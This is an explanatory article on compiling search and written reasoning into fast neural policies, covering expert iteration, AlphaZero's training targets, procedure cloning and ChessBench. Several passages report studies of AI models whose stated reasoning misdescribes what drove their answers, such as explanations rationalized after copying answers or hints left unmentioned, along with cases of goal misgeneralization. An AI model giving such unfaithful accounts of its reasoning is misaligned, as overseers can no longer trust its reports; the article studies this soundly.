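# Distilling search and explicit reasoning into fast policies, and what becomes of the reasons

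## What does it mean to compile a plan into a policy, and what could be lost?

Compiling a plan into a policy means training a fast decision rule to reproduce the choices of a slower procedure that works out consequences. In game-playing programs, a neural network can learn to immediately pick the moves that a long search would have found. Developers do something similar when they train a language model to answer without writing out the reasoning that used to lead to the answer. People seem to do it too, when a route that once took thought becomes a habit. The action can stay the same when the steps that led to it are no longer carried out, but the reason for the action may be lost.

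Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to collect reward. A *state* is a situation as the system receives it, such as the position on a chessboard or the text of a conversation so far. An *action* is something the system can do in that state. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. A *planner* chooses an action by working out what each alternative would lead to and scoring the results against an *objective*, which defines success (checkmate, for instance). An action's *instrumental justification* is that it leads to a result that serves the objective.

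The policies discussed here are mostly neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Training tunes these numbers until the network's outputs match the desired ones. One run of an input through the layers is a *forward pass*. In a language model, each forward pass yields one token, which is a word or piece of a word, so a long answer takes many passes. The intermediate text that a model writes before its answer is its *chain of thought*. In *distillation*, developers train a student model on a teacher's outputs, or train a model on its own slower outputs. A compiled policy is a student whose teacher is a planner or a written chain of reasoning. Training on a teacher's outputs may not reproduce everything about the teacher. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief on unauthorized copying, warns that malicious actors can reproduce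 a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

### Direct and amortized optimization

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge applied a pair of terms from statistics to these two ways of arriving at an action. *Direct optimization* computes the best action on the spot, for the state at hand. Given a state s and an objective J, a direct optimizer finds

a\*(s) = the action a that makes J(s, a) largest

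each time it has to act. Tree search in chess is the standard case. The program builds a tree of possible continuations for the current position, and more computing time buys a deeper tree.

*Amortized optimization* does the expensive work beforehand. It starts from a collection of states with good actions already attached, and adjusts the parameters θ of a network π to minimize

the average, over the training states, of L(π_θ(s), a\*(s))

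where the loss L measures how far the network's choice lies from the recorded one. After that, acting means evaluating π_θ(s), even in a state that no planner has ever solved.

Amortizing computation means spreading it over many problems, which can save a lot of time. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the example of a network that compresses images of handwritten digits. Solving a batch of 1,024 of the underlying optimization problems from scratch took 8 seconds. The amortized network reached solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds, a speedup that Amos puts at 25,000 times.

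Amos also defines a *fully amortized* model as one that maps the situation to a solution without accessing the objective, and this definition matters more here than the speed. Developers may well use the objective during training, either to produce the recorded solutions or to score the network's attempts, so it helps explain how the parameters got their values. But the finished network runs without the objective, unlike a planner, which uses it to choose a solution.

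Most real systems mix the two approaches, and *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, a summary of Millidge's essay, treats them as two ends of a spectrum. Systems mix them because possible futures multiply too quickly for an exhaustive search, while a network alone is only as good as its generalization from the training data. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, describe the usual compromise, in both people and machines, as "plan-until-habit", which means searching to a limited depth and using stored values to estimate everything beyond it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the game-playing program MuZero among planners that work at the moment of decision, yet MuZero's search relies on learned networks throughout. Search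 can also improve the network, as in expert iteration, where search results become training data for the network that guides the next search. Language models are mixed in a looser sense. Each token comes from an amortized forward pass, but a chain of thought made of many tokens can amount to rough planning, until training internalizes it and the model no longer writes it out.

According to the summary of Millidge's essay, an amortized policy may look like a direct optimizer in the situations it was trained on but diverge arbitrarily far from one elsewhere. A fair objection in the discussion attached to the summary is that a network could in principle learn a search procedure from data. The word "amortized" therefore describes how a policy was produced and leaves open what happens inside the network.

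### A key, a door and an exit

A small example shows what could be lost. A corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A key lies on square 1, the exit is on square 5, and a locked door stands between squares 3 and 4. The agent starts on square 2 or 3 without the key and can move left or right. It picks up the key by stepping onto square 1. Walking right from square 3 with the key opens the door, which then stays open. The agent's goal is to reach the exit in as few moves as possible.

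A planner on square 2 reasons as follows:

- The exit is on square 5, behind the door.
- The door opens only with the key, and the key is on square 1.
- Going left first gets the key in one move and the exit four moves later, five in all.
- Going right first leads to a locked door and back again, seven moves in all.
- So go left.

Now run the planner from both starting squares and keep only its choices. This is the table on which a policy trains:

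| Square | Key in hand | Door | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | shut | left |
| 3 | no | shut | left |
| 1 | yes | shut | right |
| 2 | yes | shut | right |
| 3 | yes | shut | right |
| 4 | yes | open | right |

The table leaves out the exit, the fact that the key opens the door, and the seven-move alternative that the planner rejected. But a network that reproduces all six rows has learned everything it can from this training.

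Suppose next that the door is already open when the agent starts on square 2. Going right reaches the exit in three moves and going left first takes five, so the planner goes right without the key. A literal lookup table has no row for this state. A network will still output an action, which depends on the regularity it learned in training. Both "Without the key go left, with the key go right" and "Go left if the key is missing and the door is shut, otherwise go right" fit all six rows, but the first sends the agent to fetch a key it doesn't need, while the second sends it straight to the exit. Nothing in the table favors one rule over the other, and whether richer data could reveal the objective behind the choices is a harder question.

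Something close to the useless trip for the key has happened in practice. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a maze game that rewarded it only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game and helps to explain the result. When keys are scarce, a reward for chests alone and a reward for both keys and chests favor nearly the same behavior. The two rewards favor clearly different behavior mainly when keys are plentiful. Langosco's agent isn't a compiled policy, because it learned from reward and had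 no planner to imitate, but its training was ambiguous in the same way.

### Steps that compute and steps that justify

Not everything in a line of reasoning is equally at risk. Someone adding 47 and 38 on paper writes down 5, carries 1 and gets 85. The carried 1 is a *computational step*: without it, or some substitute for it, the answer comes out as 75. A *justifying step* says why an action is worth taking, and an editor could delete it without changing the recorded action. Suppose a written trace from the corridor runs: "The key is on square 1 and I am on square 2, so the key is to my left. The key will open the door, and the exit is behind it. Go left." The opening sentence computes a direction. The middle one justifies going there, and the recorded action would be the same without it. (For a planner working out the route for the first time, the link between key and door does both jobs.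 Only once the choice is on record does it become dispensable.)

Training affects the two kinds of step differently. A student trained to produce 85 without writing the carry must still account for it, because every wrong total raises the loss. But a student trained to produce "left" isn't penalized for lacking the reason, as long as its actions match. It may still learn the reason if the training situations vary enough that representing the exit and the door is the easiest way to get all the actions right.

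The wording of a step in a language model's chain of thought is a poor guide to its role. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which pooled the results of earlier studies, found that chain of thought helps mainly in mathematics and symbol manipulation, where the steps carry out calculations. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this use with rationalization, in which the answer is already determined and the text has no effect on it. To test whether steps affect the answer, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct chains of thought from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, corrupted one step, cut off the rest and made the model continue. The continuations followed the error to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on grade-school arithmetic problems, compared with 22.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks.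 The kind of corruption differed between the arithmetic problems and the rest, but when Jia and Mu made the same numerical changes in a harder arithmetic task, 64.5% of the errors carried through. So a line of arithmetic can have no effect on the answer when the problem is easy for the model, yet be essential when it is hard.

### Three senses in which a reason may survive

Whether "the reason survives" in a compiled policy depends on whether one means that it survives in behavior, in the mechanism, or in words.

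A justification survives *in behavior* if the system's choices change correctly when the end changes, or when the action no longer leads to the end. Animal psychologists test for both. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews the first test, in which hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then devalue the food, for example by letting the rats eat their fill, and watch whether they still press when no food arrives. Rats press less after moderate training, but go on pressing after extensive training on a simple task. Daw and colleagues attribute the drop in pressing to a tree search over specific outcomes, and the continued pressing to a cache of stored values "divorced from the outcomes themselves". *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella,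 Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes the second test, in which experimenters deliver the food whether or not the animal presses. An animal that acts for the sake of the outcome then presses less often.

In the corridor, the open door changes the link. We can instead change the objective from reaching the exit to reaching a charging point on square 3. From square 2, the planner now takes one step right, while both rules that fit the table still go left for the key. This is a hard test for a policy that has no input indicating the new objective, whereas a rat that has just eaten has a full stomach as a signal.

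A reason survives *in the mechanism* only if investigators can read the goal, or the expected consequence, from the network's internal activity, and this content causally drives the choice. The usual tool for reading it is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from the activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. Jia and Mu's probes could predict whether the model would ignore, correct or follow a planted error, yet pushing the activity along a single probe direction failed to switch the behavior at any layer or strength, across 11,556 generated texts. Pushing along eight directions at once switched about a quarter of the error-following cases. These probes read a type of behavior rather than a goal, so the result is more relevant to the method than to reasons themselves.

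Langosco and colleagues found a mismatch between the goal suggested by an agent's value estimates and the agent's behavior. The agent had learned to run through a video-game level to a coin, which in training always lay beside the end wall. Its critic estimated how good each state was, and its actor chose the moves. The critic gave its highest values to states just in front of the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor continued through it all 114 times it got that far. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

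A justification survives *in words* if the system can state the reason and the statement correctly describes why it made its choice. A sensible explanation can fail this test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar training cases, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation may be good medicine and useful to a doctor, but it misdescribes how the model reached the diagnosis. Jia and Mu also cite earlier experiments in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

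A policy can satisfy one of these senses without satisfying the others. With enough rows added to the corridor table, including some for open doors and charging points, a plain lookup table will pass every behavioral test that its rows cover, though it predicts no consequences. Conversely, a network might encode "the exit is on square 5", use that content to choose its moves, and still fail when someone moves the exit, because nothing in it updates the stored location. A chess network that outputs only moves cannot state a reason, whatever it contains. A language model, however, is easy to train to state one. If each "left" in the table is paired with the sentence "because the key opens the door and the exit is behind it", the model will learn to produce the sentence along with the action. The sentence correctly explains why the planner went left. But if the model still goes left and writes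 the same sentence when the door is already open, it has copied the planner's explanation without acting on the planner's reason.

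## How does expert iteration turn tree search into a network?

A planner in a five-square corridor can compare every route to the exit, but a planner for chess or Go has to choose a few continuations to examine. In expert iteration, a neural network makes many of these choices and then learns from what the search finds. A program that starts with random play and the rules of the game can reach superhuman strength this way. What the network learns about the reasons for its moves depends on which search results go into the training data.

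### Monte Carlo tree search

The usual search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It grows a tree of positions from the current one by running thousands of simulations. In the version that Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe, the program stores a visit count n(s) for each position s. For each move a from that position it also stores n(s, a), the number of simulations that have played the move, and r(s, a), the sum of their results. Each simulation has four steps:

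1. *Selection.* The program walks down the tree from the current position. At each position it plays the move with the highest value of r(s, a)/n(s, a) + c√(log n(s)/n(s, a)). The first term is the move's average result so far. The second is a bonus for moves with few visits, and the constant c sets its weight.
2. *Expansion.* When a move leads to a position outside the tree, the program adds that position.
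3. *Evaluation.* The program estimates how good the new position is. The classic method is a *rollout*, which plays random moves to the end of the game and takes the result. Later programs ask a neural network instead.
4. *Backup.* The program carries the result back along the path, updating the counts and totals of every move on it.

When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

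Suppose a capture does well for fifty simulations, until one of them includes a reply that wins the piece back. The program now chooses that reply more often after the capture, so more of these simulations end badly. The capture's average falls, and the program uses its remaining simulations on other moves. The tree still contains the reply that refuted the capture, but at the root the refutation appears only as a lower average and a smaller share of the visits for the capture.

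### Imitating a fixed planner

In 2014, Guo and colleagues distilled a search for Atari video games into a network in the simplest way, by training the network on the moves the search chose. According to Anthony and colleagues, the network performed much worse than the search, even after training on 800,000 of the search's moves.

In imitation learning generally, the planner's own play is a poor source of training states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step on states the expert visits. An error can take it to a state the expert never visits, where it has learned nothing and may keep making errors. If each wrong step costs at most one unit, the extra cost over T steps can therefore grow as T²ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one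 in a thousand, that is 10 units, compared with 0.1 if every error stayed isolated.

Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), gathers states from the learner's own play. The first policy trains on the expert's trajectories. Then the learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would take there, and these pairs are added to the data for the next round of training. The extra cost now grows roughly in proportion to T, if the expert can recover quickly from a wrong action.

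One test of DAgger used a planner as the expert. It played *Super Mario Bros.* with full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of its actions exactly, while the imitator saw only features of the screen image. Plain imitation stopped improving as the data grew, partly because Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planner could have worked out how to get free, but it always jumped from some way off, so its record had no examples of Mario already touching an obstacle. With DAgger, the imitator reached such states itself, was trained on the actions the planner chose for them, and learned to get free. In DAgger's best setting, the imitator covered an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300.

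### The loop, and a test in Hex

DAgger gives the learner better states, but the expert never improves. Expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes this. They call the search the *expert* and the network the *apprentice*, and each round of the loop goes as follows:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself to produce positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records its result.
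3. A new apprentice trains to predict these results.
4. The new apprentice guides the search, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

Search finds strong moves in one position but learns nothing that carries over to another. The network generalizes across positions and runs fast enough to guide every step of a search. Leaving out step 4 and keeping the old data reduces the procedure to DAgger.

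Anthony and colleagues tested expert iteration on 9-by-9 Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the north and south edges with an unbroken chain, and the other tries to connect the west and east edges. Before running the loop, they checked how well a network could imitate ordinary MCTS with random rollouts and 10,000 simulations per move. Their first dataset held 100,000 searched positions, each from a different game so that the examples would be independent.

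"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" compared two training targets. Under the *chosen-move target*, which Guo's group had used, the search's final move is right and all others are wrong. The *visit-count target* is the share of simulations that each move received. The two networks were about equally good at predicting the search's move, with error rates of 47.0% for the chosen-move network and 47.7% for the visit-count network. Yet the visit-count network was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, and a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57%.

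The likely explanation is that some errors do more harm than others. If a search divides its visits almost equally between two moves, choosing the second does little harm, but a chosen-move target penalizes it as heavily as a blunder. A visit-count target penalizes it only lightly, so the network can use its capacity on positions where the choice matters. The visit shares also contain information about moves the search did not choose, which helps the network guide later searches.

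Three DAgger batches of 100,000 positions each, drawn from the network's own play, added another 120 Elo. The final network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, without running any search itself. That is too few games to show that it was stronger, but it had drawn level. (Its teacher was a modest one, with no learned knowledge to guide it.)

The bigger gain came from using the network to guide the search. Anthony and colleagues added a bonus to the selection formula that was proportional to the network's probability for a move and shrank as the search visited that move more often. The guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games. It ran at half the speed, but this mattered far less, since doubling the simulations of the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original. After further rounds of training, and with a second output that estimated who would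 win, the program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion, when both ran the same number of simulations. Apprentices from late in training comfortably beat earlier experts.

Expert iteration works less well with a weaker search. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) trained Hex networks with three different searches as the expert. The differences in strength between the searches compounded over training, and the network that learned from MCTS finished well ahead of the other two.

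### AlphaZero's rule, target and loss

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known version of the loop. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with no game knowledge except the rules and a few settings. Given a position s, a network with parameters θ outputs a pair (p, v). The vector p contains a probability p_a for each move a, and is called the *prior* when it guides the search. The number v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

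At each position in the tree, the program selects the move a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · p_a · √N / (1 + n(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that played a from s, n(s, a) is their number, N is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and the constant c sets the weight of the bonus. A move with a high prior gets many early visits, but each visit shrinks its bonus, and Q increasingly determines the choice. AlphaZero has no random rollouts. It evaluates each new position with v.

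After 800 simulations the program turns the visit counts at the root into shares, π_a = n(s, a)/N. During training it picks its move at random according to these shares, which keeps the games varied, and it adds noise to the root prior for the same reason. When the game ends, each stored position has a vector of shares π and a final result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then minimizes

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + k‖θ‖²

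The first term penalizes errors in predicting the result. The middle term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. The last term discourages large parameters, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and k is a small constant.

AlphaZero trained its chess network on 44 million games of self-play. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading chess engine of the time, and lost none, though it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Each type of game needed its own network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the algorithm is general, but a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

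AlphaZero stores every position of a game, so long games contribute more examples than short ones, whereas the original Hex experiments kept one position per game. In *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020) tried correcting for game length and two other ways of changing the mix of positions. The average benefit across fourteen board games was small, but early training improved a great deal in some of them.

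### What the visit counts measure

In this example, a chess position has three legal moves, and the search runs 1,000 simulations with c set to 1. Move A puts a rook on an open file, B captures a pawn and C retreats a bishop. We assume the average values stay constant throughout the search to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Move | Prior p | Average value Q | Visits | Target π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
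| A, rook move | 0.30 | 0.400 | 700 | 0.70 |
| B, pawn capture | 0.60 | 0.338 | 250 | 0.25 |
| C, bishop retreat | 0.10 | 0.352 | 50 | 0.05 |

These visit counts follow from the selection rule. The rule gives A a score of 0.400 + 0.30 × 31.6/701, or 0.414, and B and C also score 0.414. The program visits the move with the highest score, and each visit shrinks that move's bonus, so the scores stay nearly equal.

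The search has overturned the network's preference for the capture. But B still has five times as many visits as C, despite its lower average value, because its prior was 0.60. Visit shares combine the search's findings with the network's prior probabilities, so they don't rank moves by merit.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what kind of mixture this is. They showed that the visit shares approximate the probabilities y that maximize

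Σ_a Q_a y_a − λ · KL(p, y)

The sum is the average value of a move drawn according to y. KL(p, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ_a p_a log(p_a/y_a). It is zero when y equals the prior and grows as y moves away from it. The search therefore favors better moves, with a penalty for leaving the prior. The penalty's weight is λ = c√N/(m + N), where m is the number of legal moves. In a long search, the weight shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so quadrupling N about halves it and gives the values more influence.

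The problem has an exact solution, y_a = λp_a/(α − Q_a), where α makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the table above, it gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to two decimals. The search sends each new simulation to the move whose extra visit would raise this problem's objective fastest. If the exact solution stays constant during the search, each move's share of the visits ends up within about (m − 1)/(m + N) of its exact value, which is 0.002 here.

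The approximation is poor with few simulations. Visit counts from five simulations are too coarse to capture fine differences among as many as 18 actions, and a good move may get no visit at all. Grill and colleagues modified MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, to use the exact solution instead of visit counts, and tested it on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. With five simulations per move, the modified program did much better than the original, and most of that gain came from training on the exact solution. From about 24 simulations upward, the two performed about equally well.

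Imitating the search can therefore improve a policy, because the target is the old policy shifted toward moves with higher values. But little information from the search reaches the network. Checkmate and everything that leads to it affect the target only through one number per move, Q, and the network doesn't even receive Q separately.

### What reaches the network

The search in the table supplies the position and the vector (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) as training data. When the game ends, its result is added, say +1 for a win. With the network's old probabilities, the cross-entropy term is 1.09. Training can lower it to 0.75, the minimum for this target. If v was 0.35, the value term is (1 − 0.35)², or 0.42.

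The training example discards the rest of the search. Suppose the capture was inferior because Black could reply with a knight move, win the pawn back three moves later and keep the more active pieces, and the rook move prevented this. The tree contained that line and the alternatives the search rejected. The training example records only that the capture should get 0.25 instead of 0.60. The target would also be the same whether the search gave B 250 simulations because B was nearly as good as A or because B had a strong prior. In the 2017 Hex experiments, Anthony and colleagues could summarize each plan, the product of 10,000 simulations, in well under a kilobyte.

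Training the value output v on real wins and losses ties it directly to the objective. But every position in a game shares one final result, which a blunder forty moves later can change, so the result can't restore the reason the rook move was better than the capture.

As in the corridor, varied training positions may still lead the network to represent the knight reply, even though the target omits it. The loss would reward this only indirectly, as it would any other feature that predicted the shares equally well. Whether the network represents the reply matters little as long as the program searches before each move, because the next search can find the knight move again.

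### Training on the steps of the search

Developers can also keep more of the search. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, train a network to reproduce the planner's intermediate steps and then its action. Ordinary imitation, which they call *behavioral cloning*, minimizes −log π(a | s), the penalty for giving the expert's action a low probability in state s. Procedure cloning records a sequence x = (x₀, …, x_L) of the planner's intermediate states as well, and minimizes

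−log p(a | x, s) − Σ_ℓ log p(x_ℓ | x_<ℓ, s)

where x_<ℓ stands for the steps before x_ℓ. When the network acts, it has no planner to consult. It generates the steps itself, one after another, and derives the action from them.

The clearest test used mazes. The expert was breadth-first search, which searches outward from the agent until it reaches the goal, then traces the path back to find the first move. Each recorded step was a snapshot of the cells visited so far. Behavioral cloning reached nearly 100% success on its training mazes but 0% on new 32-by-32 mazes, so it failed because it didn't generalize, not because it lacked capacity. Procedure cloning did generalize to the new mazes.

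A third network had to predict the same snapshots as a side task but chose its action separately. The side task helped in smaller mazes but not in the large ones. This network and the procedure cloning network both trained on the search's steps, but only procedure cloning made the action depend on them. Training on the steps was therefore not enough in the large mazes when the network could choose its action without using them.

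The method is harder to apply to MCTS, whose tree is too unwieldy to record in full. For five miniature Atari games, Yang and colleagues kept only the best line the search found. The network first predicted the image at the end of that line, then the moves in reverse order, and finally the move to play now. It outscored behavioral cloning, including when the games became harder or sometimes repeated an action at random. In the chess example, this record would include where the rook move leads but omit the knight reply that refuted the capture, because that reply belongs to a rejected line.

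Yang and colleagues say that procedure cloning teaches the network "how and why" to act. This is fair for the maze, since the network gets its action from a path it has traced back from the goal. But the network has to generate the steps every time, so it loses part of the speed that compiling was meant to provide. *Thought Cloning* (2023) found a similar benefit for steps expressed in words. In a simulated world of simple tasks, agents that learned to imitate actions and synthetic thoughts did better than agents that imitated actions alone, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

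### From game search to language models

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (September 2026), Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues trained language models on records of game search. Their experts were MuZero-style programs that ran 50 simulations per decision in four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. Each record contained the chosen move, the visit shares, value estimates and some of the continuations. A program replayed every move in the record to check that it was legal, then turned the record into a short explanation.

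The explanation contains much less than the record, leaving out the numbers and mentioning at most one alternative and one reply by the opponent. It compares the chosen move with the alternative only if the search valued the chosen move at least 0.05 higher, or if the replayed lines ended in a better result. One published Connect Four example reads "Column 4 is preferred to the tempting column 7", and adds that the opponent's reply in column 1 doesn't end the game. This states the preference without giving a reason. Another example does better, naming the threats that a move leaves on the board and the reply that would spoil an alternative.

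Training a model to write these explanations had mixed results. In the more successful method, the model writes its own answer, while a frozen teacher that can also see the explanation assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each step. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the teacher's. Like DAgger, this guides the learner in situations created by its own choices.

With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6, although the search records contained no mathematics. Its win rate on games outside the training set rose from 15% to 45%. In a control, where the records came from a simple rule-following bot that did no searching, the same training raised the scores to 33.9 and 35%, almost four fifths of the gain in mathematics and two thirds of the gain in games. The remaining 2.7-point difference in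 mathematics is smaller than the 4.7-point difference found in a set of tuning runs between two versions of the search-based training that differed mainly in how the teacher changed over time.

Other models gained less. Qwen3-8B, with its written reasoning switched on, rose from 53.7% to 62.7% in the games and did not change in mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 45% to 50% in the games, as it did with the rule-following bot, and fell slightly in mathematics. The method also covers only half of the expert iteration loop. The language model learns from the search but never guides it, so improving the model doesn't improve the search.

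## How strong is the network once the search is taken away?

The simplest test of a compiled policy is to have the network play without search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) did this with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. The program was rated 5,185 Elo with five seconds of search per move. The same network without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. By the Elo formula, this gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Yet the network alone was only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which had used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

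The gap in strength between the network alone and the network with search depends on the amount of search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small chess network by self-play for two and a half days. The network was rated 1,658 with no search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations added about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137.

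### ChessBench

Both of these networks learned to guide a search, but in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play without one. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every distinct position as a win percentage, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The dataset, ChessBench, has about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion scored moves. Scoring them all with a single copy of Stockfish would have taken about 24 years.

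The networks are transformers, the type of network used in most language models. Given a position and one legal move, the network predicts which of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100% contains the move's score. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted score. It never examines the opponent's replies. Memorization can't explain the results on chess puzzles, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in the training data.

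The largest network, with 270 million parameters, earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against bots. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games while bots play on, that the two groups rarely meet and so their ratings may not be comparable, and that bots punish the network's occasional tactical blunders more reliably. Their paper describes 2895 as grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids that label because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

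Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. A "policy only" player picks the network's most probable move. A "value only" player evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the best one.

| Player | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
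| ChessBench transformer, 136 million | no | 2259 | 94.5% |
| ChessBench transformer, 270 million | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
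| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest transformer finished 412 Elo points below its teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9%. AlphaZero lost 693 points and Leela lost 566 when they played from the policy alone, without search. The programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so comparisons between them are rough.

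Distilling the search into a network didn't always save much time. The largest transformer took 57 milliseconds per move, far less than its teacher's roughly 1.5 seconds. But Leela with 400 simulations took only 116 milliseconds and was rated 559 points higher than the transformer.

Ruoss and colleagues trained smaller versions of their networks on a million games to compare kinds of training data. A network that predicted the score of every move finished 492 Elo points above one that predicted only Stockfish's chosen move, partly because it had about thirty times as many training examples. When each network had 40 million examples, the lead shrank to 252 points, and a network that scored positions instead of moves led the chosen-move network by 264. As in the Hex experiments, the chosen move alone was a poor target. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on a full distribution over moves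 would close most of the gap.

Depth mattered too. With the parameter count held roughly constant, networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles. More layers allow more steps of calculation within one forward pass, which a network would need if it carried out something like a search internally, but these scores alone can't show whether it does. Giving the teacher, Stockfish, ten times as long per move made little difference to puzzle accuracy, which was 83.3% compared with 84.0% before.

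### Dithering in won positions

When the ChessBench networks are winning easily, they sometimes switch from one winning plan to another without finishing the game, because of their training labels.

Stockfish normally gives its evaluation c in hundredths of a pawn, which Ruoss and colleagues converted to a win percentage:

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it gives the number of moves to mate instead. The researchers labeled every such case 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in twelve received the same label. The top one of the 128 intervals starts at 99.2%, so it also groups these mates with every advantage above about thirteen pawns.

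In one game against a human rated 2145, the 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three moves with a knight check on h6, but it played a knight check on d6, which led to mate in five. Both moves belonged in the top interval, so only small errors in the predicted scores separated them. On the next turn the network received the new position with no record of its previous moves, and nothing in its training favored continuing the same mate. It could keep switching between winning plans, so each move would preserve the forced win but the mate might never get closer.

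This matters because each extra move is another chance for the network to make a mistake. If it had a 1% chance of throwing away the win on each move, it would fail to win about 3% of the time if it finished in three moves, and about 39% of the time if it wandered for fifty. The network also can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which is a draw, because its input doesn't include earlier positions. Ruoss and colleagues report that it sometimes draws, or even loses, from overwhelmingly won positions.

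The remedy was to bring back search. When the network scored all of its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. The online ratings therefore include some help from Stockfish in finishing won games.

The labels were correct. A mate in five is a certain win for Stockfish, which can search again on each of the next four moves and find the rest of the mate. But the label describes what happens if Stockfish makes those moves, and in the game the network has to make them. A planner that prefers shorter mates makes progress because it can compare their lengths. The training target recorded that a mate was reachable but omitted how many moves it would take.

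The same thing would happen in the corridor with the key and the door. The agent can reach the exit from every square, so a label for "chance of reaching the exit" would be 100% everywhere. An agent that perfectly maximized this label could walk back and forth forever without leaving, because every move would lead to a square labeled 100%.

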